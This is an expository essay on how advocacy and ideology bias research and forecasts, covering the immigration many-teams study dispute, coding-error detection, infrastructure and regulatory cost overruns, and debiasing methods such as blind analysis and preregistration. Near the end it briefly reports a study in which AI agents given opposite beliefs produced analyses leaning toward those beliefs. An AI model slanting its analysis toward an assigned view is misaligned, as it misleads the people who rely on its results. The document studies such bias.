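The supporters' average is six percentage points higher than the opponents'. But analysts on both sides found a fall of 10% when they used the firms' reports and no change when they used hospital admissions. Their views caused the whole difference between the averages by affecting which count they chose. A statistical model that controls for the choice of count would show no effect of the analysts' views, because it compares only analysts who used the same count.

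A control of this kind is a mistake only when the analysts' views influence the choice. Suppose instead that training teaches economists to prefer reports from firms, and that they are also more likely to support permits for unrelated reasons. The supporters' average would again be higher, even though nobody's opinion of permits had affected their work. The analysis should then control for training, because it came before both the opinions and the choice of data. The table would look the same in either case, so a researcher needs other knowledge to decide which controls belong in the model.

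This argument is sound, but it explains only part of the difference between the two papers. Breznau and colleagues also reported simple correlations between researchers' attitudes and their results, without controlling for design choices, and these were not significant either. In the supplement by Borjas and Breznau, the gap between the two extremes is also not significant without controls (0.05, with a 95% range of about −0.01 to 0.11), but it becomes significant once the model controls for the teams' disciplines. Removing the design choices from the model was therefore not enough to reveal a clear effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau also had to control for discipline, and their critics doubt that they did so correctly.

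### Five choices that separated the teams

If views on immigration affected the results, they must have done so through the analyses, since every team had the same question and the same main data. Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine answers about several government programmes into one measure of support;
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow;
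- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have things in common;
- whether to include every country available;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

A competent researcher could defend either answer to each of these questions, and no single choice made much difference, but the combinations did. The teams used 58 combinations, and for each one Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates that used it to get what they call the expected result. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. After the usual adjustments, the pro-immigration teams' combinations had expected results 0.058 higher than those of the anti-immigration teams, or 68% of the 0.085 gap. When Borjas and Breznau measured a team's ideology by the share of its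 members with strong views, the five choices accounted for 54% of the gap.

These percentages may overstate how much the five choices contributed to the gap. If only one team used a certain combination, the expected result for that combination is that team's own average. If every team had used a different combination, each expected result would have equaled the team's average, and the five choices would have seemed to explain the entire gap even if other decisions had caused it. Something similar must have happened at the extremes, where only one kind of team used the combinations. A stricter test would calculate each team's expected result from other teams' estimates, but this can't be done for combinations that only one team used.

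The data also do not show how the teams arrived at their choices. Some may have tried several models and discarded the unwelcome results, while others may have used the method they always use. Borjas and Breznau offer the fairly innocent explanation that research takes time and people stop looking once they have an appealing result. This can favour a researcher's side even if she intends no bias, because each extra search raises the chance of finding a result she likes. Borjas and Breznau expect AI to make such searches much easier for researchers with strong views, although they think someone might also train an AI system to detect ideological bias.

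Participants graded written descriptions of other teams' designs without knowing who had written them or what the teams had found. The moderate teams scored 0.35 standard deviations above average, the anti-immigration teams 0.03 above and the pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. The graders are unlikely to have favoured their own side, because nearly half of the participants strongly supported more relaxed immigration laws and very few wanted tougher ones, yet the pro-immigration teams scored lowest.

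A design with a low grade was not necessarily bad, because the graders had all just reproduced Brady and Finnigan's study and may have marked down unfamiliar designs. Borjas and Breznau accept that an unusual design may sometimes be closer to the truth. They repeated their analysis, giving more weight to designs with high grades. This should have reduced the gap if poor work had caused it, but the gap rose slightly, to 0.090.

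### The dispute over four teams

Later in 2026, Auspurg and Brüderl reported in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that they could reproduce Borjas and Breznau's figures, but that the result depended on three questionable decisions. The most disputed is how Borjas and Breznau sorted the teams by discipline. Many teams included people from several disciplines, so there was no obvious way to do this. Borjas and Breznau's model gives each disciplinary category its own starting level and compares teams within it. A team alone in its category has no effect on the estimated gap, because there is no other team to compare it with.

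According to Auspurg and Brüderl, the original coding left out four teams, with 80 estimates between them, whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they changed the coding to include these teams, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Four of 71 teams can change the result because one side of the comparison has only nine teams.

Auspurg and Brüderl's two other objections are that Borjas and Breznau departed from the 2022 paper in how they constructed the outcome and in how they weighted the estimates. They say the effect also disappears if one returns to the earlier methods. The 2022 paper expresses the estimates in standard deviations, while the 2026 paper expresses them as changes in probability. Standardising rescales each estimate by an amount that depends on how widely its variables are spread, so an estimate that is extreme on one scale may be ordinary on the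 other. Weights matter because some teams submitted one estimate and one submitted 124. Borjas and Breznau gave each team the same total weight, which prevents teams with many estimates from dominating the result but lets a team with a single estimate count as much as one with dozens.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which sides with the critics, quotes a further objection from their paper. It concerns suppression, in which two variables may appear unrelated until a researcher adds a control, and then become clearly related. Auspurg and Brüderl say that suppression is rare and that, without a theoretical reason to expect it, it is often a sign that the model is wrong.

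A difference between disciplines can partly hide a real ideological gap, an effect called suppression. Suppose, with invented figures, that political scientists' methods give estimates 0.08 higher than sociologists' methods do, and that within each discipline, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.08 higher than anti-immigration teams' estimates. If three quarters of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists and three quarters of the anti-immigration teams are political scientists, the overall averages will differ by only 0.04. Comparing teams within each discipline would correctly show a gap of 0.08.

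Borjas and Breznau give a general reason to control for discipline: disciplines differ in their training and methods and may also shape people's political views. This is a good reason, but it does not explain why the control should make the gap larger, since such differences could just as easily create a false gap as hide a real one. To answer the critics fully, they would need to show that the disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers also tend to use methods that produce lower estimates.

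Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the critics have presented no new evidence that calls for a correction. They call the claim of a coding error false and point out that their original paper acknowledged the limits of a small sample and second-hand data.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an error. Borjas and Breznau found and corrected a clear coding error in the data for the 2022 study, which recorded both a team of three and a person working alone as teams of two. Sorting mixed teams into disciplines is different because there is no single correct list of categories to check against. A list that leaves four teams without a comparison may be a poor choice without being an error of that kind. For judging whether ideology affected the results, whether the list counts as an error matters less than whether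 the gap remains under other reasonable ways of sorting the teams.

Borjas and Breznau tried two other ways of classifying teams by discipline. The gap was 0.068 when they used only the lead author's discipline and 0.080 when they gave every combination of disciplines its own category, and both results were statistically significant. The second test can do little to answer the criticism, because it divides 71 teams among 28 categories and must leave some teams alone in theirs. The first is more useful if it gives the four disputed teams other teams to be compared with.

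Each side, having already taken a position on the answer, also counted how often the result appears across many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a looser threshold than usual (a 10% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84. According to passages quoted in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was significant in only three of these, the original model and two close variants. Both counts can be correct, because each depends on which versions the researchers chose to run. If hundreds of versions share one doubtful decision, they are not hundreds of separate confirmations. A critic can also lower the success rate by adding many versions that avoid a decision that was right.

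Nine teams are too few to tell a modest gap from none, so a result that is not significant does not show that the gap is zero. The unadjusted 95% range of −0.01 to 0.11 includes both zero and 0.085. The blog post's author therefore goes further than the evidence in suggesting that the study may have inadvertently shown the absence of any detectable bias. Borjas and Breznau consider a comparison of the 31 pro-immigration teams with the other 40 more reliable, because the groups are closer in size. The adjusted gap in that comparison is 0.040, but again the gap is smaller and not significant without controls for discipline.

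Even a gap that survived every check would not show that the researchers' views caused it, because they came to the study with those views, whereas Spamann assigned law students to sides at random. For instance, pro-immigration teams scored over half a standard deviation higher on statistical skill than anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau adjust for this, but the teams may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The organisers would also see each researcher's answer about immigration law, so some opponents of immigration may have given a moderate answer and ended up in the wrong group, which could have made the gap look too small.

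A new study could settle much of this if it recruited similar numbers of researchers from each side, fixed the categories, outcome and weights in advance, and recorded every model the teams tried. The result would still be hard to apply to professional advocates. The teams in this experiment had little at stake, since they were not advising a government and would get a publication whatever they found.

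The wide spread of results is much less disputed than its cause. Because the results vary so much, campaigners on either side could find a competent team whose significant result suited them, without influencing any researcher.

### Errors that give the expected answer

Choosing a model is a matter of judgement, but some steps in an analysis are either right or wrong. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, cite a large replication project that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals. If researchers were equally likely to catch an error regardless of the result, the remaining errors would make published results less precise without favouring either side. Ferman and Finamor tested whether people are more likely to catch an error that produces a surprising result.

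The experiment took place within a real recruitment process for research posts at the World Bank in 2024 and 2025. The 1,036 participants were candidates who took a programming test and agreed to share their answers. About 94% had a master's degree or were studying for one. The main analysis used the 807 who had shown, in an earlier question, that they could run a standard regression.

The candidates first read the results of six real trials of programmes that matched teaching to each pupil's level. All six programmes had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The candidates then guessed the effect of a similar, imaginary programme, and more than 87% chose a figure in that range. Finally, they received data on the imaginary programme from two states and estimated its effect in each.

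Missing test scores were coded as 99 in the data, a trap that candidates could avoid by reading the accompanying notes. Candidates who removed the 99s would find that the programme had almost no effect in either state. Candidates who treated them as real scores would find a large effect, and its direction depended on which version of the data they had received. For a random half of the candidates, the mistake made the programme look harmful in the first state (−0.16) and helpful in the second (0.15). For the other half, it made the programme look helpful in the first state and harmful in the second.

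Candidates were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when it produced the unexpected result. Because Ferman and Finamor assigned the versions at random, differences in ability are unlikely to explain this. To keep the test fair, they let candidates correct their answers at the end. Only the final answers counted towards the job, while the experiment used the first ones.

There are two ways to estimate the effect from these data. The first compares how many people in each group caught the error in the first state. The second compares how many people in each group missed it in the first state but caught it in the second. Some of these people caught it because the second result was unexpected, and others because the two results contradicted each other. Only the group that saw the helpful result first includes both kinds of people, so the difference between the groups shows how many were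 reacting to an unexpected result. Ferman and Finamor had not planned to use the second method and adopted it after noticing that it was more precise. That is a good reason, but choosing a method at that stage can also favour a welcome result, so the planned comparison deserves more trust.

The figure of 20% is a relative increase, and its importance depends on how many people catch the error in the first place. Suppose 1,000 analysts each make a mistake of this kind. For 500 of them it produces the expected result, and for 500 it produces the opposite. The percentages here are invented:

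| Detect the error when the result is expected | Detect it when the result is unexpected | Remaining errors that support the expectation | Remaining errors that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 450 | 440 |
| 50% | 60% | 250 | 200 |

In the first row, most errors remain, but they nearly balance. In the second row, far fewer remain, and more than half of them point in the expected direction. More careful checking makes the results more accurate overall, but the remaining errors can be more one-sided.

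This is expectation bias, the same fault that Jeng suspected in early measurements of the pressure of light. It is not evidence about advocacy, because the candidates had no reason to want the imaginary programme to succeed, and those who wanted the job had a strong reason to get the right answer. It was also sensible to be somewhat more suspicious of a result that contradicted six earlier trials.

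An analyst who supports AI permits usually both expects and hopes that the evidence will favour permits. An experiment could separate the effects of expectation and hope by giving all participants the same earlier trials to read, while promising some a bonus if the programme works and others a bonus if it does not.

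## Forecasts by interested parties compared with outcomes

Once a government has built a railway or enforced a rule, researchers can compare the forecasts about it with what happened. They could compare the 73 teams' results only with one another, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Many of the forecasters also had more at stake than a publication, because a favourable forecast could get their project approved.

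### Costs and traffic of transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the final construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, adjusted for inflation, with the estimates that decision-makers had when they chose to build them. The projects were in 20 countries and were completed between 1927 and 1998. The final cost was higher than the estimate in 86% of cases, and 28% higher on average. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

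In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), the same three researchers compared forecast and actual traffic in the first year of operation for 27 rail and 183 road projects. On average, railways carried 39.5% fewer passengers than forecast, or 51.4% fewer excluding two German projects that the researchers treated as outliers. A railway with an average cost overrun and 39.5% fewer passengers than forecast would cost about 2.4 times as much per passenger as forecast. Road traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as too high.

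The researchers included every project for which they could get good data, so the sample was not random. They think managers of the worst projects are the least likely to release their figures, which would make the true overruns larger than those in the sample.

### The argument for misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that lying explains the cost overruns better than error does. They reach this conclusion by elimination:

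1. Honest mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low, but nearly nine in ten were too low.
2. Honest forecasters should improve with experience and better methods, but the overruns did not shrink over 70 years.
3. Optimism could explain errors in one direction, but a whole profession is unlikely to stay too optimistic for that long.
4. Promoters gain from low estimates, which help to get projects approved, and they rarely face a penalty for them. Deliberate underestimation therefore fits the record best.

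They say this is not final proof. Their most direct evidence comes from interviews by the researcher Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. Wachs's sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

The second and third steps assume that forecasters find out how wrong they were, but a railway may open ten years after the forecast, when the forecaster has moved to another job. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) reports that Swedish planners check estimates against final costs far less often than they should, largely because comparable data are rarely available. Forecasters who seldom learn of their mistakes could keep making them without intending to mislead anyone.

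The traffic study contains a counterexample to the first step. Danish road traffic fell after the oil crises of the 1970s, for the first time in decades. Forecasters built the fall into their models and kept it there after traffic recovered. Within about ten years, the error in their forecasts grew from 3% to 55%, with actual traffic far above their predictions. Planners who wanted new roads had a reason to predict more traffic, so an advocacy motive probably doesn't explain the error.

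### Why built projects disappoint even when forecasts are honest

Suppose a ministry is considering ten railway lines, each of which would cost $100 million. Its analysts are honest but imprecise. They estimate five of the lines at $80 million and five at $120 million, so their estimates are right on average. The ministry can afford five lines and builds the ones that look cheapest. All five then cost 25% more than the estimate, and nobody learns that the other five estimates were too high.

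Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens under very general conditions. Let X be what a project would really be worth and Y the forecast of its worth. Even if the average of Y − X is zero across all candidates, the average among the chosen projects is above zero:

E(Y − X | chosen) > 0

Approved projects tend to fall short of their forecasts when a better forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead, even if the forecast does not settle the decision. The effect resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Choosing projects by forecast still gives better results than choosing at random, but a stricter threshold for approval makes the average shortfall larger.

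To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 candidate road and rail investments in Sweden and treated the official figures as true. They then added random errors and picked the 100 projects with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated on average, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%. Selection alone could therefore produce the 28% average overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, if early estimates are imprecise enough.

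The rail passenger forecasts are harder to explain by selection. Even with the two German projects included, Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the average overestimate at 65%, about twice the largest effect on benefits in the simulation's main runs. Selection could still be the full explanation, but only under more extreme assumptions, such as tougher competition between projects or less precise forecasts. Selection by predicted traffic should also have made road traffic fall short of forecasts, but on average it did not, perhaps because governments choose roads for other reasons.

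Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

### Changes of plan and the choice of starting estimate

Some projects cost more because features are added after the first estimate. The builders of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences. Critics of the overrun figures say it is unfair to compare the cost of the improved railway with an estimate for the original one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out such items at first because the project is more likely to win approval without them. To separate honest improvements from items deliberately left out, a researcher would need to know what each change cost and when the planners first thought of it. According to Eliasson, Swedish planning documents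 usually record the changes at most, and rarely their cost.

The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate a researcher starts from. Eliasson followed Swedish projects from their first appearance in the national investment plan. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between then and the point when they were ready to start. But the final cost of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 was only 4% above the estimate at the government's final go-ahead. Critics and defenders of the planners could therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their side.

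It is better to compare outcomes with the estimate that people used when they really decided. Sweden formally decides at the go-ahead, but the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the earlier estimate may matter more. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, considers this early commitment the main problem, regardless of why the estimates were too low.

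His data suggest another innocent cause. The most common change in estimated cost was close to zero, but a few projects with huge increases raised the average. For example, a tunnel might cost $100 million in three cases out of four, and $300 million in the fourth, if the rock is bad. An analyst who gives the most likely cost will say $100 million and will usually be right, but similar tunnels will cost $150 million on average, 50% more than she said.

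Most of the Swedish cost increases came at the stage when outside supporters had the strongest reason to make a project look cheap and planners knew least about the ground and the design. Eliasson thinks the Administration itself had little to gain from misstating costs, because its budget does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. He doubts that anyone can tell how much of the early underestimation is deliberate.

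### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

In a debate over regulation, a company that opposes a rule usually gains if people expect the rule to be expensive, while an agency that wants it gains if they expect it to be cheap.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared regulators' predictions with later assessments of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for six. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for part of the study, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there, so the researchers had some interest in the findings. But if agencies had been lowering their cost estimates to get rules adopted, underestimates should have been more common.

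A rule can cost less than expected because it affects fewer companies than expected. Suppose a regulator expects 40 AI developers to need permits, at $1 million each, but only 25 apply because the rest either never planned a large training run or ignored the rule. The total cost is $25 million instead of $40 million, although the estimate for each developer was correct. The rule also covers fewer models, so it probably reduces risk by less than the regulator promised. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind caused much of the overestimation of total costs. For EPA and federal workplace safety rules, regulators overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it.

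Agency procedures also contributed to overestimates of cost. Agencies sometimes relaxed a rule after estimating its cost, or gave the highest plausible cost because the law encouraged them to. They may also have corrected low estimates more often than high ones, since companies have much more reason to complain when an estimate is too low.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys comparing the predicted and actual costs of regulation and found that overestimates were generally more common than underestimates. The margin was narrow in a 2005 survey by the US Office of Management and Budget, which found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 roughly accurate predictions. The surveys also share cases, so they are not independent.

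Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that neither of the usual measures proves bias. One measure is how often the prediction was too high. If a rule's cost has the same odds as the tunnel's, $100 million in three cases out of four and $300 million in the fourth, a regulator who predicts the average, $150 million, will predict too high a cost three times out of four without being biased. The tunnel's analyst seems to err in the opposite direction only because that analyst reports the most likely cost instead of the average.

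The other measure is the average ratio of predicted to actual cost. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased prediction is $100 million. The ratio will be 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, an average of 1.33, so the prediction will look a third too high.

In his own test, Simpson compared 18 pairs of predicted and actual costs and found no clear bias, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate one. He concluded more firmly that the predictions were often badly wrong, regardless of the direction of the error.

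### Industry forecasts and agency forecasts

Industry probably overestimates more than agencies, but few studies have checked the forecasts of both for the same rules. In a 1980 study for the EPA, which Simpson describes, consultants compared forecasts of what companies would have to spend on equipment under five rules from the 1970s. The EPA had overestimated the spending almost as often as industry, in three cases compared with four.

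Industry's forecasts look worse in other studies. In 1997, Hart Hodges examined 12 environmental and workplace rules, focusing on industry's estimates. All the predictions were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. A Swedish study of European negotiations also found industry's predictions consistently too high. But these studies covered different rules from the studies of agencies' forecasts, possibly ones whose costs were harder to predict. Harrington and colleagues deliberately did not score industry's estimates.

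A company that expects to gain from a rule may not want it to look expensive. Harrington and colleagues note that the chemical firm DuPont owned patents on substitutes for CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and may have expected to gain from a ban. A large AI developer might likewise understate the cost of a permit requirement that it could easily meet and that would burden its smaller rivals more.

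### How much innovation explains

Environmental campaigners often say that regulators overestimate costs because they fail to foresee new technology. Their favourite example is the American programme to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations, which gave companies tradable allowances to emit the gas. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s an allowance for a ton cost about $150.

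In the working paper version of their study, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators consistently overestimated the cost per unit of rules that used economic incentives. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), concludes that unforeseen innovation was important where regulators had overestimated the cost per unit, especially under these rules. Such rules usually let companies choose how to comply, which gives them a reason to look for cheaper methods.

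However, innovation does not explain the cases in which regulators misjudged how many companies a rule would affect or how far emissions would fall. Harrington and colleagues also raise the question of why railways and tunnels usually cost more than expected, when new technology should make them cheaper too. One possible reason is that companies under a rule save money by finding a cheaper method, while railway builders may have less reason to look for one. Eliasson says that Swedish project managers have little incentive to cut costs while they remain within the estimate.

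### What think tanks cite

Nobody can score a forecast of a policy's effects if the policy was never adopted. If an opponent defeats a permit rule by predicting that developers would move abroad, that prediction is never tested. Many policy reports also make no forecast precise enough to score, but researchers can still study what those reports rely on.

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined citations among 231 American think tanks in documents published between 1998 and 2021. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks favored their own side by a ratio of more than two to one. Left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited their own side over the period, while right-leaning ones showed no clear trend.

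Think tanks cited their allies less when both the citing and the cited document referred to scientific research, and less still when that research was among the most cited in its field. This pattern held on both sides, and also when the researchers compared citations from the same think tank. Instead of allies, the think tanks mostly cited organisations that the researchers classed as non-ideological, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research, rather than their opponents.

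Kim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether using science makes think tanks less partisan or whether less partisan subjects attract more science. They recorded who cited whom, but not whether the citing document described the cited work correctly.

These patterns cannot show that an analysis is wrong. A report on permits might cite only allies because no one else has studied how to detect hidden training runs. Another might cite both sides but misrepresent them. The raw ratios also depend on how much each group publishes, since members of a large group have more allied work to cite.

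### Motive and error in the records

Unlike experiments, records of forecasts and outcomes can show how large the errors are in real decisions. Spamann's law students argued a case for ten minutes, with no consequences for the defendant. The transport records cover 70 years of forecasts that helped governments decide how to spend billions of dollars.

Experimenters, however, can assign people to sides at random. In the records, promoters chose their projects, governments chose which ones to build, and only the chosen projects have an outcome. Several explanations then predict much the same pattern:

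| Explanation | Costs mostly underestimated | No improvement over decades | Larger errors where projects compete for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promoters are sincerely too optimistic | Yes | If they rarely see their mistakes | Possibly |
| Analysts report the most likely cost | Yes | If they keep the same method | No |
| Governments choose the projects that look cheapest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

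The last column is relevant to a suggestion by Flyvbjerg and colleagues that road estimates may be better than rail estimates because American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote. Lying could explain this, but selection could explain it equally well, because a project that has to compete is more likely to win if its forecast is too favourable.

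Even clear evidence that promoters' wishes caused the errors would not distinguish fraud from what MacCoun calls hot bias, because the records would contain the same forecast and outcome in either case. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what the planner thought at the time, from interviews like Wachs's or from earlier drafts and private forecasts.

Comparing forecasts of the same project or rule by people with opposite interests helps separate motive from selection, because both sides are predicting the same outcome. The 1980 study did this for five rules. Even then, the two sides' forecasts might differ because companies know their own costs better than a regulator does. If so, the companies' forecasts should be closer to the actual cost.

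## Methods for checking an analysis, and the evidence for each

The legislator has to vote on the permit rule years before anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. In the meantime, she can check how the analysts worked or ask them to work differently. The methods for doing this address different distortions, and some have stronger evidence behind them than others. An advocate who is determined enough can comply with nearly all of them and still keep his original conclusion.

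### Uneven scrutiny

The easiest way to stop holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard is to consider the opposite. For example, before accepting a study in which permits reduced accidents, a supporter of permits asks whether he would have accepted the same study if accidents had risen. *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment* (Lord, Preston and Lepper, 1984) tested the idea in two experiments with 150 participants, one on new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite, or giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

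Spamann also reminded his law students to be neutral, but most of the gap remained. People who want to be fair may not know what to do differently, and asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task.

Other tests have used anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested number influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a larger test on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. After seeing a high or low number, participants decided how many days staff should have to answer a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance. Some first had to give two reasons why the number was inappropriate, which reduced its influence. An exploratory comparison of subgroups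 suggested that the effect depended on the context. An earlier attempt to use education to overcome anchoring in public service had failed.

The officials in this survey had no cause to defend, so the result is most useful for a neutral official who has to make her own estimate just after reading a campaigner's claim that the permit office would cost $500 million a year. The experiment on social issues is closer to an advocate's situation, but its participants' jobs and reputations did not depend on the answer.

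An advocate can also do the exercise badly. If the campaigner has to give two reasons why $500 million might be too high, she can write that rents may fall and inflation may slow, then leave the figure unchanged. This is harder when an opponent supplies the reasons and she has to answer them in writing.

**Blind analysis** goes further, because the analyst does not have to imagine a different result. He doesn't know which result he has. As Stanford News (2015) explains, a computer alters the data so that the scientists cannot see their real findings until they have nearly finished the analysis. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in experimental psychology, says that the procedure needs at least two parties, a data manager and an analyst. For a study of whether permits reduced accidents in other industries, they could work like this:

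1. The data manager shuffles the labels that show which countries had permits.
2. The analyst cleans the data, chooses the years, the kinds of accident and the statistical model, and writes these choices down.
3. The data manager restores the real labels, and the analyst runs the analysis he has chosen and publishes the result.

In the earlier example, trying ten specifications raised the chance of a welcome result from 20% to 89%. If the labels are shuffled, the analyst can try all ten and the chance stays at 20%, because he can't tell which specification will give the result he wants once the true labels are restored.

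A weaker disguise, such as adding the same secret number to the accident rate of every country with permits, would not achieve this. The analyst could not tell whether accidents had fallen, but he could still see which specification gave the largest fall. Shuffling, however, destroys any real connection between having permits and, say, being a rich country, which the analyst may need to know about when he chooses his model. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want more fields to adopt blind analysis, name two main obstacles. One is this difficulty of disguising the data while keeping the features that a proper analysis requires. The other is that researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes desirable results harder to get.

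Blind analysis is common in several areas of physics, according to Inside Higher Ed, but MacCoun and Perlmutter themselves say future research will have to establish how well it works. Many researchers don't take even the simpler precaution of working without knowing which subjects received which treatment. Nautilus' *The Best Way to Reduce Research Bias Is Hiding in Plain View* describes a survey of 492 studies in ecology, evolution and behaviour. Of the experiments that confirmation bias could have affected, only about 13% reported working blind.

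A surprising result is often the first sign of a mistake, and blinding hides that sign from the analyst. In Ferman and Finamor's experiment, candidates were more likely to notice the miscoded test scores when the result looked wrong. A blinded analyst may therefore miss more errors in total. But he lacks this warning whatever the result, so the errors that remain should not favour his side.

Hiding the labels is also a weak check when the analyst already knows the data. A supporter who has written about nuclear accidents for ten years will recognise the countries without their labels. An analyst can also get around the check by announcing, after the labels are restored, that the analysis has a problem and needs changing. Sometimes the analysis does need changing, so a ban on later changes would be a mistake. The legislator should ask to see the result both before and after any changes.

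### The reversal test

Some double standards favour whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this, which they call the reversal test:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, where a critic thinks that the change would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the critic about changing the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad too, ask her why the present value should happen to be better than those on either side of it.
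4. If she has no good answer, suspect her of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are.

Bostrom and Ord give the example of a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people think its effects on society would be bad, but nearly all of them would also object to lowering intelligence. They must then believe that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most quantities can take a wide range of values, few of which are local optima, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks we are already at one.

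Bostrom and Ord consider four replies. The first is that evolution may have tuned the quantity, as it probably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body. The second is that the change itself may cost too much, which is a fair argument against introducing the metric system in the United States. The third is that the possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. The fourth is that we have no moral reason to create people who are better off, only to benefit those who will exist anyway. They argue that none of these replies succeeds in the case of intelligence.

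A second test addresses the question of costs. In its scenario, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a gene therapy would raise it by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody deliberately damages their brains. Almost nobody would recommend doing that. The outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so someone who accepts both steps has little reason left to reject the therapy in that case.

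Bostrom and Ord cite a survey in which California electricity customers, some with reliable service and some without, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the reliable service that the first group had. This is good evidence for status quo bias, but not for the claim that people judge better after applying the reversal test.

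If a country already requires permits for computation above some limit, the reversal test suits the debate over whether to lower that limit. An opponent of lowering it should be able to say whether she would raise it, and if not, why not. She may have a good answer, such as that the regulator compared six possible limits before choosing this one. The test is less useful for deciding whether to require permits at all, since that is a yes-or-no choice. Bostrom and Ord add that the test's results are less definite for large changes.

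An advocate can also choose which quantity to discuss. For example, a form's supporter asks whether anyone wants fewer safety checks, while an opponent of the same form asks whether anyone wants more paperwork.

People sometimes use "reversal test" more loosely, to mean asking whether they would accept the same reasoning if it led to the opposite conclusion. A comment on the online post *reversal tests in argument and debate* recommends this as a check on bias but points out that Bostrom and Ord meant something different. The looser version is much closer to considering the opposite.

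### Selective search

A public commitment made in advance can stop an analyst from trying many specifications and publishing only one. Before seeing the results, the analyst publicly states which data and specification they will use and what finding would count against their position. A supporter of a policy can do the same for a single link in its mechanism, for example by writing, "I think regulators can detect hidden training runs. If they miss more than three of the ten in the trial, I will put the probability that they can below 40%."

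A plan submitted in advance stops an analyst from discarding an unwelcome result, but the analyst can still plan to use a method that tends to give welcome ones. All 73 teams in the immigration study submitted plans before they ran their tests, and their estimates still varied widely. Requiring everyone to estimate the same quantity may not be enough either. In Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, AI agents assigned opposite beliefs about immigration still got results that leaned towards those beliefs under this requirement.

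Vague plans give even less protection, because a plan such as "We will compare accident rates, with suitable controls" rules out almost no analyses. An organisation can also register five plans and mention only the one that worked, so a reader needs to see every plan it registered.

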